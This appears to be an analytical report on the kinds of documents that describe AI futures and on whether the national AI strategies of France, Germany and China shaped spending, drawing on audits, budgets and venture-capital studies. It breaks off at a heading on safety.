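# Preferred futures and possible futures in AI strategy documents

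## Three ways of writing about the future of AI

Governments, companies and research groups write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in national strategies, which governments began to issue in 2017, in essays by the heads of frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), and in reports that describe several possible futures. They can present the same idea as a prediction, as one possibility among several, or as a goal. For example, a writer could predict, "By 2035, AI will do half of today's office work." A writer describing several possibilities could say, "By 2035, AI could do half of today's office work, but it could also do a tenth of it, or nearly all." A writer setting a goal could say, "By 2035, AI should do half of today's office work, and the government will retrain the people who did it."

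The three versions differ by only a few words, but each is open to different objections. Someone who doubts the prediction can point to slow adoption in offices. Slow adoption is a weak objection to the possibility, which does not have to be likely. A better objection is that the writers left out another future that matters. A critic of the goal can agree that AI is able to do the work and still not want it to.

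A normative vision describes a future its author wants and usually how to reach it. Exploratory scenarios describe contrasting futures that could happen, and their authors do not choose among them. A predictive scenario describes what its author thinks will happen, or will happen if some condition holds. This report uses the word "scenario" broadly. *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008), a handbook for the German Development Institute, defines a scenario as a description of a possible future situation and the path that leads to it. It also notes that many analysts treat scenarios as hypothetical constructs with no claim to represent reality.

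### Six types of scenario

The division into three comes from futures studies, a field that grew out of American military planning in the 1950s. Its practitioners have long distinguished possible, probable and preferable futures, as the futurist Roy Amara did in the 1970s and 1980s. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) kept the three-way split but sorted scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. It placed two types of scenario under each question. The table gives the question behind each type, as Goeminne and Mutombo explain it in *The Field of Scenarios*, and an invented example.

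| Kind | Type | Question | Example: AI and office work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | On present trends, office employment falls 15% by 2035 |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | The same estimate, if the price of AI services halves in 2028 |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | Four versions of how good foreign AI models become and who may buy them |
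| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | How a wage subsidy works out in each of those four versions |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | Existing colleges retrain enough clerks to keep unemployment below 5% |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the prevailing structure blocks the necessary changes? | The state replaces taxes on wages, because too few people earn them |

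Classifying documents by the question they answer, rather than by the kind of future they describe, is useful when the preferred future is also the expected one. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) points out that "preferable" is a value judgement, while "possible" and "probable" are mostly judgements about how the world works, and that a preferred future can be anything from the expected one to an outlandish one. So a government can want exactly what it expects. Its forecast and its vision would then describe the same future, but they would still answer different questions.

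Planners use external scenarios when they have little influence over events. A small country cannot do much about the pace of American or Chinese AI development, but its officials can write several scenarios with different paces and stress-test a proposed policy by checking how it would perform in each. To choose which futures to write, planners commonly list the forces that bear on a decision, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and keep the two that rank highest on both, called the critical uncertainties. Crossing these as two axes gives a grid of four futures, which the planners then develop into stories. What-if scenarios can look similar, and Goeminne and Mutombo admit that the border is hard to draw, but exploratory scenarios usually look further ahead and differ from one another in structure, while what-if scenarios mostly change one event.

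For transforming scenarios the main method is backcasting, which means starting from a chosen future and working back to the steps that would produce it. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years; the subtitle of the paper is "A recipe for people who hate to predict". Goeminne and Mutombo trace the practice to studies in the 1970s of, for example, energy systems without fossil fuels or nuclear power, and reduce the many versions to three stages:

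1. The planners choose targets. POSSUM, a transport project, took a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions as one target and an end to public subsidies for transport as another.
2. They design one or more images of a future that meets the targets, and test each image for feasibility, inner consistency and attractiveness.
3. They work out the technological, political and economic paths from the present to the image, including any point at which a current trend would have to break.

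Problems at the third stage often send planners back to the second. Suppose the target is that AI does half of office work by 2035 with no rise in unemployment. The image then has to include new work for the former clerks, and the path has to include places where they can train for it. If colleges could train only a third of them by 2035, the planners would need a different image. A vision written without this stage may describe a future that no available path leads to. Backcasting does not test the target itself. In most studies the target comes from outside, from a formal study or a survey of stakeholders, although in the early 1990s researchers began to involve expert groups and ordinary citizens in choosing it.

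### Why predictions need a category of their own

Forecasts are a third kind of document, distinct from visions and scenarios. Like a vision, a forecast describes a single future, but its author may dread that future. Forecasts are often titled "scenarios", but a forecast's author has chosen among the possible futures. AI 2027, for example, is a forecast written as a story. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were among the first to write scenarios, would have refused to use the word for predictions. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios anyway, because many people who do this work use the word that way.

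Readers who mistake one kind of writing for another can draw the wrong lesson. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, used the computer model World3 to simulate future population, production and resource use. Goeminne and Mutombo hold that the model's output was a conditional prediction of where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. Many readers took it as an unconditional prediction, decided it had been wrong, and came to distrust futures studies more generally.

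Visions also contain predictions. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has normally assumed that AI will matter a great deal to the economy, and it may give that assumption no more than a sentence. Using three categories instead of two lets a reader separate the prediction from the vision and ask what evidence supports it, rather than accept or reject the whole vision as a matter of values.

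### A test for classifying documents

Three questions sort most documents: whether the document includes futures the author dislikes, whether it gives likelihoods, and whether it names who must act.

Exploratory scenarios should include unwelcome futures and develop them as fully as the welcome ones. A national strategy can instead mention an unwelcome future briefly, for example by warning in its foreword about the country falling behind. Voros calls such futures "un-preferred" and treats them as the shadow of the preferred ones. A brief warning of this kind supports the strategy's vision but does not turn it into a set of scenarios. A forecast can also describe an unwelcome future, since forecasters often expect things they would rather avoid.

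Predictions can be recognised by their likelihoods, given as percentages or in phrases such as "most likely" and "on current trends". Exploratory scenarios generally don't include them. The word "will" can express either a prediction or a goal. "Our country will lead the world in AI by 2030" reads like a forecast, but a minister who writes it is usually making a pledge. One way to tell the two apart is to consider how the writer would respond to bad news. After two years of weak investment, for example, a forecaster would lower the estimate, while a minister with a goal would ask for more money.

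The author tells actors what to do only in a normative vision, so naming who must act is a sign of one, particularly when the document also has dates and budgets. Actors also appear in forecasts, where they do what the author expects, and in strategic scenarios, where the author describes several things they might do and how the results vary.

Not choosing a preferred future does not make exploratory scenarios more neutral than visions. In *Technology Futures*, the German academy of engineering, acatech, argues that no technology future is objective, because every one contains assumptions and value judgements, and that authors should disclose the values, agendas and interests behind theirs. This matters particularly in the choice of axes. Goeminne and Mutombo report an argument by van 't Klooster and van Asselt that the two critical uncertainties used as axes are chosen by the participants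 rather than discovered in the world. If a ministry picks the speed of AI progress and the rate of business adoption, it will get four futures about growth, none of which need address who controls the systems.

Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be "hybrids", and cite those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combine predictive, exploratory and normative elements. They write that a common sequence is to explore widely first, then pick a goal and build paths to it. In AI policy, the same organisation may also take different approaches in separate documents. Britain's government has published both a growth plan and five scenarios for 2030, and one group wrote both the forecast AI 2027 and the plan AI 2040. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays from AI companies, finds that the essays' specific technical claims partly serve to make their larger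 vision of civilisation's future credible. The test works better on passages of such a text than on the whole.

### How a description of the future might change it

Sorting documents does not explain how a document could have any effect. Two lines of research in the social study of science offer explanations at different scales.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in 2009. They studied half a century of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea to explain how big technology projects and a nation's sense of itself shape each other (Nerlich 2015), so their first definition concerned nations. In *Shaping the future*, Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne trace the concept to its broader 2015 definition, "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared ideas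 of how people should live together, and advances in science and technology are supposed to both make that way of life possible and serve it.

Each part of that definition is a condition, and together they are hard to meet. "Collectively held" excludes the private hopes of one chief executive. "Institutionally stabilised" means that ministries, laws, budgets or companies keep the vision going after the people who started it have moved on. "Publicly performed" means that people act it out, for instance in speeches and launches. So one strategy paper is not an imaginary, though it may be evidence of one, and a researcher has to establish separately whether others share its vision. Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for the earlier stage. *The Compulsory Imaginary* explains this as the future that the people closest to a technology put forward with authority, including the authority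 to define which futures are possible and which are desirable.

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology affect what people do now. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) gave the field a common introduction in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and investors still have to keep funding it. A promise at that stage can attract money, skilled people and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

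Promises can also become requirements, which is the central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993). One of its examples is the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente later developed the idea with Arie Rip. Suppose researchers announce that AI tutors could teach every child to read. A ministry accepts the claim and writes it into a programme with a budget and a deadline. The researchers now have to deliver AI tutors by that deadline because their funding depends on it. A neighbouring government sees the programme, fears being late and starts its own. By then, a researcher with second thoughts would have to let down the ministry, the companies that hired staff and the schools that bought equipment. This is lock-in, the point at which money, institutions and promises make a chosen path hard to leave. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard,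 2021) describes the same process, in which promises make a new technology appear necessary and coordinate the expectations of the many actors who sign up.

Statements that help bring about what they describe are performative. The term comes to this subject from studies of economics, where Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie argued that theories and models help create the markets they are meant to explain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of AI's dangers for usually leaving this factor out. This matters for the typology because performativity is not limited to visions. A confident forecast can draw in investors who then make it true, and an alarming one can lead people to prevent what it describes.

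How strongly visions of the future affect AI is a separate question. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, create an illusion of consensus that it is feasible, and so shape research, investment and policy. The paper interprets the promises but does not measure the investment. The Moon landing, a favourite example in futures studies, is also weak evidence that visions produce their futures. The Voroscope's *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* describes it as President Kennedy's preferred future, which was only possible in 1961, then became plausible and probable, and happened in 1969. A very large budget would explain that sequence equally well, and Cold War rivalry might have produced the budget without Kennedy's speech.

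### Three claims and the evidence they need

Three claims about normative visions recur in arguments over AI policy. The first is that visions steer investment towards the future they describe. The second, crowding out, is that the preferred future draws attention, money or staff away from work on AI's risks. The third, legitimation, is that visions make past choices, or the authority of those who made them, appear justified.

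Reading the documents cannot establish any of these claims. Close reading can show that a strategy promises growth on every page and gives risk two paragraphs, but not that it led an investor or a regulator to act differently. Establishing each claim requires a measured change in money, attention or consent, evidence that the change came after the strategy, and a comparison case.

To show that a vision steered investment, funding has to change after the vision appears. This is hard to check, since a strategy may announce funds that a finance ministry approved months before. It also requires a comparison with a similar country, region or industry that had no such vision over the same years. Otherwise, a general boom in AI could be mistaken for the effect of a strategy published just before it. Amounts spent are better evidence than amounts pledged. Van Lente adds in *Navigating foresight in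 a sea of expectations* that technical development is already full of formal and informal expectations, so an official vision is rarely the first or only promise its readers have met.

A vision of AI's future crowds out work on AI risk only if that work would have received more without the vision. If a ministry's AI budget doubles and its ten risk specialists stay in their posts, the ministry spends a smaller share of the budget on risk but has not cut its risk work. Useful evidence of crowding out would be a drop in risk staff, or in parliamentary hearings or research grants on risk, soon after a vision is published, with no such drop in a comparable agency or country that published none. A vision could also have the opposite effect, because drawing attention to AI may draw some attention to its dangers.

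If a vision serves as legitimation, it justifies choices already made, so the choices come first, and dated contracts, budget papers or minutes can show this. But a contract that predates the vision shows only that the vision did not cause the decision. To find out whether the vision won acceptance, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, ideally in an experiment that assigns them at random. They can look for a change in consent in survey answers, votes, or the number of objections to a new data centre.

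## The national AI strategies of 2017 to 2020

China's State Council published a national plan for AI in July 2017. By the end of 2018 the French, American and German governments had issued documents of their own, each describing a future in which AI made the country richer, safer or better governed. These normative visions came from governments that could also allocate money and write rules, so they are a good place to start checking whether a vision steers investment.

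Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared fourteen documents from the four countries. They included documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had labelled an AI strategy and that contained some measures for steering AI. They added one American document from 2021 because the presidency had just changed hands. The Chinese documents were the 2017 plan, an action plan for industry and a white paper on technical standards. The German documents were the AI strategy of November 2018, a broader strategy for high technology and the government's comments on a European white paper. The French documents were a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, a speech by President Macron and a government web page. The American documents were the summary of a White House summit with industry, two defence documents, an executive order and an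 announcement about research infrastructure.

They read all of these closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes fitted together as an argument. They say they did not focus primarily on policies or funding. They give no counts of how often each theme appears, so readers have to trust their choice of quotations. The mixture of documents also makes countries harder to compare, because a presidential speech and a defence department summary would differ in tone even if the same government had written both.

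### The shared argument

In all four countries Bareis and Katzenbach found politicians and officials making the same case, in three steps.

The national strategies begin by presenting AI as inevitable. Macron said of the AI revolution that "it is happening today", and Chinese planners wrote that AI "will profoundly change human society and life". Some politicians presented AI as a break with everything before it. Others presented it as the latest in a line of national achievements. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, for example, listed American oil and American medicine before turning to machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach think both versions make it seem that AI arrives by itself and people can only adapt.

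The strategies then present AI as necessary because other countries are competing for it. "The fast beat the slow," German officials wrote in the country's high technology strategy. The US Department of Defense warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Once a government has tied AI to prosperity and security, anyone who opposes AI seems to oppose those too.

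The third step is to present the future as uncertain and therefore in need of leadership. Kratsios spoke of "new industries we can't yet imagine". The Chinese planners wrote, "We must strengthen organizational leadership", and Macron told his audience, "you can count on me".

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the first, because a president can do little to lead an unstoppable force. They argue that this inconsistency helps politicians present a technology as unavoidable and themselves as the people who will make it turn out well. A more charitable reading is that someone can believe a technology is coming whatever one country does and still think that the country can influence who benefits.

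The first step is a prediction, and much of it has held up. Bareis and Katzenbach called AI "severely hyped" in 2021, but France's public audit body, the Cour des comptes, wrote in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that few technological breaks in history compare with it. A government can be right about the size of the change and still be wrong that nobody had a choice about its direction, which is the claim Bareis and Katzenbach object to most.

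### Four imagined societies

The German government imagined Germany as a careful industrial country that would use AI mainly in manufacturing, under the brand "AI made in Germany". AI would serve security, efficiency and sustainability while protecting each citizen's "freedom of action and self-determination". Bareis and Katzenbach find these goals vague and trace their vocabulary to the German constitution.

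Macron imagined humanist progress led by the state. He invoked Descartes and Prometheus, and the French government wanted to use AI to detect disease early, help areas short of doctors and support zero-emission transport. In the Trump administration's vision, AI would empower the American worker and the government would mostly not interfere; Kratsios promised to remove barriers "wherever and whenever we can". *Global AI race*, a 2018 essay by Bareis and Katzenbach, also describes a military side to the American vision and notes that ethics and privacy did not come up at the White House summit.

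The Chinese planners imagined a society that the state could monitor and adjust. To maintain social stability, they wanted systems that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and warn officials of trouble early. Macron had warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control, a future close to the one the Chinese planners wanted.

Paltieli read several democracies' strategies as political texts and argues that governments treat citizens as having autonomy over their personal data while also expecting them to share it for the common good. Macron's plan fits this description. He wanted citizens to have "the mastery over their own data", but also wanted data on health, transport and farming pooled on shared platforms, with the state as a trusted third party.

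A country's vision of AI can change after an election. In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports that dealt with fairness, safety and international cooperation. Less than two years later, the Trump administration had taken a market-led and patriotic approach. The study's fourteen documents do not include the Obama reports, so its "American" vision comes mostly from one administration.

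### From vision to lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach then argue that such visions help to produce the futures they describe. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government describes AI as inevitable and necessary, and gives it a national character.
2. It attaches research money, support for business, ethical principles and regulation to this vision.
3. The money and rules lead to projects, infrastructure and organisations.
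4. Having made public promises, politicians have to deliver or lose their reputation, and turning back becomes costly.

Only the first step rests on evidence that Bareis and Katzenbach collected themselves. For the second, they can cite government announcements, but they call the resources "massive" without tracing actual spending. They infer the last two steps from the sociology of expectations, above all from Van Lente and Rip's account of how a promise becomes a requirement, and they hedge accordingly. They write that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects", and they expect lawsuits, sceptics and falling governments to get in the way. In the abstract, they drop the "might" and give the strategies "a performative lock-in function".

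If the argument is right, governments will have kept funding what they promised and found it hard to abandon programmes. Auditors and members of parliament have since obtained figures that allow a rough check of this for France and Germany.

### What France did with its promise

Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI over his first term, which ended in 2022. Bareis and Katzenbach already saw a "striking" gap in 2018 between what Villani had proposed and what the president committed to. Of Villani's four priority sectors, Macron mentioned only health and transport, and he did not take up the proposals on retraining workers. The Cour des comptes later reconstructed the budget for 2018 to 2022, in millions of euros:

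| Strand | Planned | Committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Support for the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state committed 83% of what it had planned, but this is limited evidence that the strategy steered spending, because most of the money came from existing ministry programmes and investment funds and some of it may have gone to AI anyway. Officials used these sources because they wanted to make announcements quickly without setting up new schemes. When the auditors asked for the figures, officials had great difficulty reconstructing them, partly because they could not say what share of general funding belonged to the strategy. The defence ministry ran its strand separately, and without it the commitments come to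 about €900 million.

The third step of the argument, from money to institutions, is best supported in research. The French government set up four institutes with a total of 150 research chairs, funded about 300 doctoral contracts, and opened a supercomputer, Jean Zay, whose capacity had more than doubled by June 2022. The auditors concluded that giving priority to research had kept France from falling behind.

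There is much less sign that the government was under pressure to deliver or locked into its plans. It spent nothing on the higher education strand, and officials gradually stopped tracking their own indicators. They also cancelled a €77 million programme on digital education after more than two years of work, although the prime minister had announced its launch. For the second phase, the government announced €1.5 billion of state money in 2021 and then budgeted a third less. By the end of June 2025 it had used 35% of that budget.

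The parts that set the French vision apart were carried out least. Macron had announced four priorities: research and training, open data, help for the economic sectors most affected by AI, and an ethical framework. According to the auditors, the first phase concentrated on research and left most of the rest aside. About a third of Villani's recommendations had still not been acted on in 2025.

The Health Data Hub, a platform meant to gather the health data of everyone treated in France, came closest to Macron's pooled data. The government spent about €80 million on it and opened it early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic. It had placed the data on an American company's cloud. That October the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that it could not rule out requests for the data from American intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform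 to a European provider within two years and missed the deadline. In January 2022 it dropped its request to the privacy regulator for permission to hold a copy of the main health databases. The state had a vision, a budget and an institution, but the project moved slowly because the two halves of the vision that Paltieli describes, sharing data and controlling it, conflicted.

The French state has continued its AI strategy, launching a third phase in February 2025. In the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government counted more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018, and a report by the Sénat puts the cost at €2.4 billion. Both totals seem to include money planned for the second phase but not yet used. The first phase's commitments and the second-phase money used by mid-2025 add up to about €1.6 billion.

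So France stayed committed to AI in general but was quite willing to drop particular plans for it. This is some evidence of lock-in, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could also explain the continued commitment, since a government with no earlier strategy would probably have started spending on AI then too.

### What Germany did with its promise

Germany's 2018 strategy promised €3 billion by 2025, and in December 2020 the cabinet raised the sum to €5 billion. In 2024, the federal government told the opposition that it had made €3.5 billion available so far (Bundesregierung, 2024). It had paid out €1.97 billion of this, less than the sum originally promised, and committed another €1.04 billion.

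The source of the money matters more for the lock-in argument. The budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 supplied €500 million each, together half of what was promised in 2018. A further €2 billion came from the 2020 economic stimulus package, the government's response to the pandemic. The strategy may explain why ministers considered AI when they were choosing what to fund, which would be a real effect, but the amount depended on a recession that nobody had in mind in 2018.

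Germany also funded academic posts. The Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen*, a local news report on another government answer to parliament, mentions 150 additional AI professorships. German professors usually hold their posts for life, so professorships are harder to reverse than a grant programme. They are probably the best German example of lock-in in Bareis and Katzenbach's sense.

Less is known about results. The Bundesrechnungshof (2025), the federal audit office, criticised the government's digital strategies as mere inventories without sufficiently measurable goals. The criticism concerned the digitalisation of public administration rather than AI, so it does not show whether the AI strategy worked. Any strategy with the same flaw, however, would be hard to audit.

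In both countries, the visible pressure to deliver came from parliament. The German figures are public because the opposition asked for them. In France, the deputy Antoine Valentin sent the minister for AI a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that contrasted the government's latest announcement, of €109 billion, with the auditors' findings. This is the mechanism Bareis and Katzenbach had in mind, in which politicians have to answer for their promises. So far, it has more clearly embarrassed them than led to spending.

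It is hard to tell from France and Germany whether the vision changed spending, because few comparable countries lacked a strategy. *Missing Persons* examined 68 countries and the European Union, of which 43 had an AI strategy by October 2022, including most of the richer countries. France and Germany also shared a European target, which the European Court of Auditors (2024) gives as €20 billion of public and private investment for 2018 to 2020 and €20 billion a year for the following decade. A French ministry that raised its AI budget in 2019 could have been responding to Macron, to Brussels or to what other governments were doing.

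### Whose vision?

Bareis and Katzenbach write about a single French or Chinese vision, although they acknowledge that such visions are usually multiple and contested. In interviews published in 2025, researchers spoke to 40 people who work on AI in Germany, the United States and China, and found three competing visions in each country.

In Germany, officials, industry associations and campaign groups wanted strict rules to secure the country's independence in AI. Companies and unions thought the European rules were too general and put cross-border cooperation first. A third group, strongest among academics, wanted people to treat AI as a tool under human control. In the United States, companies and the government talked about winning a race, while academics, journalists and campaigners compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. Even in China, where the state has the most control,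 interviewees complained that official support favoured large companies and that the industry chased quick profits instead of basic research.

This weakens the first premise of Bareis and Katzenbach's lock-in argument, that a vision is shared widely enough for people to organise their plans around it. If a ministry, its universities and its companies want different things, each can push for funding to go to its own priorities, and the next government can choose another vision that already has supporters. The French budget, in which research funding grew and support for the economy shrank, is at least consistent with this.

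The interviews are limited as evidence about 2018 because they took place after ChatGPT, when many more people had opinions about AI, and because the Chinese interviewees included no journalists or campaigners. People in all three countries described AI as a race and worried about falling behind, which supports one part of the earlier study. The argument from competition may be the only part of these visions that people in most camps accept.

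Governments made little effort to find out whether the public shared their visions. *Missing Persons* found that only 18 of the 43 governments had tried to involve citizens in writing the strategy, and four could show that public comments had helped shape the final text. France did more than most. Villani's team heard from 400 experts, 1,639 people took part in an online consultation and about 3,000 answered a survey. But Macron then passed over many of the report's proposals, so participants had much less influence over the budget than over the report.

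### Warnings instead of alternatives

In the passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, other futures appear only as threats. The Pentagon warns of American decline, for example, and Macron of an Orwellian state. The governments use these futures as reasons to act, but none describes one in detail or asks how its own policy would perform in it. Bareis and Katzenbach add that a frightening future makes unpopular decisions easier to justify, and that the option of not using AI for a given purpose is no longer discussed.

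France had to revise its AI programme because it had planned around a single future. The government announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, without anticipating generative AI, which produces text and images. It later added €136 million for generative AI and cut the planned funding for research clusters from €450 million to €360 million. There were already signs of the technology at the time, as the BigScience project was developing Bloom, a language model that the auditors rate as similar to GPT-3. France did not manage to turn Bloom into anything like ChatGPT. Scenarios that treated fast progress in language models as a critical uncertainty might have prompted officials to prepare. However, the auditors attribute the failure to weak project governance and a lack of companies and money behind the project, which a scenario exercise would not have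 fixed.

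## China's 2017 plan and the money that followed it

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan sets a target size for the AI industry at each of three dates but has no total budget, whereas France and Germany promised sums of money and then spent less. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls the plan "aspirational". The plan closely fits the definition of a normative vision because it describes one future, dates it and assigns the work.

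| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

Roughly, the core industry is companies that make AI, and the related industries are companies that benefit from it, though the targets come without a definition of either. The 2025 target for the core industry was worth about $59 billion at the time. The core industry had to grow by 20% to 22% a year to get from each target to the next.

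Targets like these are easier to check than Macron's vision of humanist progress. But they don't measure what the government did for the industry, since an industry can reach a given size without state help.

### How the plan reached local budgets

A State Council plan works largely by making other parts of the government write their own plans. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan for AI, and DigiChina's *Translation* shows that it had concrete measures of progress. The education ministry followed with a plan for universities. Its purpose, stated in the opening lines of *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to implement the State Council's plan. Provinces and cities set targets too, and local officials, whose careers depend partly on meeting them, then look for money and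 companies. This still happens, and in the Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*, the city's goal for 2026 is larger than the State Council's 2025 goal for the core AI industry in the whole country.

In late 2017 the science ministry also named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a "national team", each responsible for an open platform in one field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. It added more companies later. The state was a customer too. The State Council wanted AI in hospitals, courts, city management and policing, where public bodies do much of the buying.

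Much of the investment came from guidance funds, which central and local governments set up with private venture capital to invest in sectors the state has chosen. Wei, Ang and Jia date these funds to 2005 in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, so the 2017 plan gave an existing type of fund a new sector to prioritise.

The State Council told officials to use existing money wherever they could. It planned one new research megaproject and grouped many existing programmes around it, including those for chips, robots and brain science. This makes it hard to say how much of the later "AI spending" was new, because a robotics laboratory from 2015 could become part of the AI effort in 2018 without receiving any more money.

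### What the money did for companies

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared government and private venture funds that invested in Chinese AI companies. The government funds spread their money over more of the country. They backed companies with weaker records, such as those that had produced less software, but these companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Of the AI companies that received both kinds of money, 71% got the government's first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI. Private funds were especially likely to follow when a company's hometown government had invested directly despite the company's weak record.

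Beraja and colleagues attribute this partly to information. A city government may know a good local company that investors in Shanghai have never heard of, and its investment can bring the company to their attention. But a company that starts with little software can grow quickly in percentage terms, and private investors may follow the state because they expect public contracts, whatever they think of the company. The study also compares only companies that received money, so it cannot show how they would have done without any.

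Three of the same economists also studied police contracts for facial recognition. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more government data later wrote more commercial software than those with less access. This is better evidence of an effect, because all the companies had won police contracts and differed mainly in the data they got. But police forces were buying surveillance systems before 2017, so the effect is due to procurement and only partly to the plan.

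The evidence of waste is stronger for guidance funds as a whole than for AI. Wei and colleagues counted more than 1,800 funds by 2021, with a combined target of about $1.5 trillion, but only 26% had reached their fundraising targets. The shortfall was worst away from the coast, where there were fewer good private partners and companies to invest in. Changes of local leadership also set funds back. So local governments, like the French state, announced more than they invested. For AI, the Stanford brief does not settle whether the innovation was worth the cost.

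Officials worry about regions all building the same thing. In July 2026 the spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks by 2030 and warned regions not to rush in all at once (*發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong Economic Journal).

### The 2025 targets and the results

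The industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and above the target for 2030.

This looks like an enormous success, but the target may have been low or the definition of the industry generous. The estimates come from a research institute under the industry ministry, which has an interest in the result. They also fit together loosely. The institute put the industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025), and reported 40% growth for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Together, these figures imply a 2025 total of about 1.26 trillion yuan or more, while Xinhua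 reported only that it topped 1.2 trillion. That discrepancy is small next to a threefold overshoot, and the definition would have to be far too broad for the target to have been missed.

The other goals for 2025 are less precise. The State Council wanted wide use of AI in manufacturing, and by the end of that year more than 30% of larger manufacturers used it. It also wanted some technologies to lead the world. Open models, which anyone can download and run, arguably do. Chinese ones accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over a year, against 15.8% for American ones, according to a study cited in ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Downloads measure popularity more than quality, and the models are free, but the figures are still relevant because the 2017 planners had described China as short of original results and influence abroad.

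The targets for related industries are close to untestable. Almost any company that uses AI could count towards 5 trillion yuan.

### What would have happened without the plan

The Chinese state was already funding AI before July 2017. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, dates from May 2016. Government venture capital had been growing rapidly since 2014, which *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) attributes to a reform of the Budget Law unrelated to AI. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* says the state's share of the money in yuan venture funds rose from 20% in 2014 to 41% in 2023.

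Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds invested in much the same industries as private ones, with more weight on manufacturing. If the plan had strongly steered state money towards its chosen sectors, the difference would probably have been bigger. But the investments would also look similar if private funds had followed the government.

Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that shares in CSG Smart Science & Technology, an AI-related company, rose by as much as 9.3% when the plan came out. One stock, which the reporter picked because it had moved, is weak evidence of how investors reacted overall.

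ChatGPT can explain only part of the industry's growth. Chinese officials already put the core industry at more than 400 billion yuan in 2021, a year before ChatGPT and four years ahead of the target. ChatGPT, and then the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, can explain the growth since then. The industry grew by 24% in 2024, close to the pace that the 2017 targets implied, and by 40% in 2025.

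The government also did not foresee all the companies that would matter. Its national team included Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, were founded in 2023, too late to be chosen, and DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund. The plan may still have helped them, since universities had expanded AI teaching and DeepSeek hires mainly from Chinese universities.

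China would very probably have had a large AI industry without the plan, because it had big internet companies, plenty of engineers and a state already moving into venture capital. The plan most plausibly changed where the money went, by giving officials in less favoured cities a reason to back AI companies that private investors had overlooked. The study of venture funds is consistent with that, but it does not measure how much of the shift was due to the plan.

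### Safety in the plan and since

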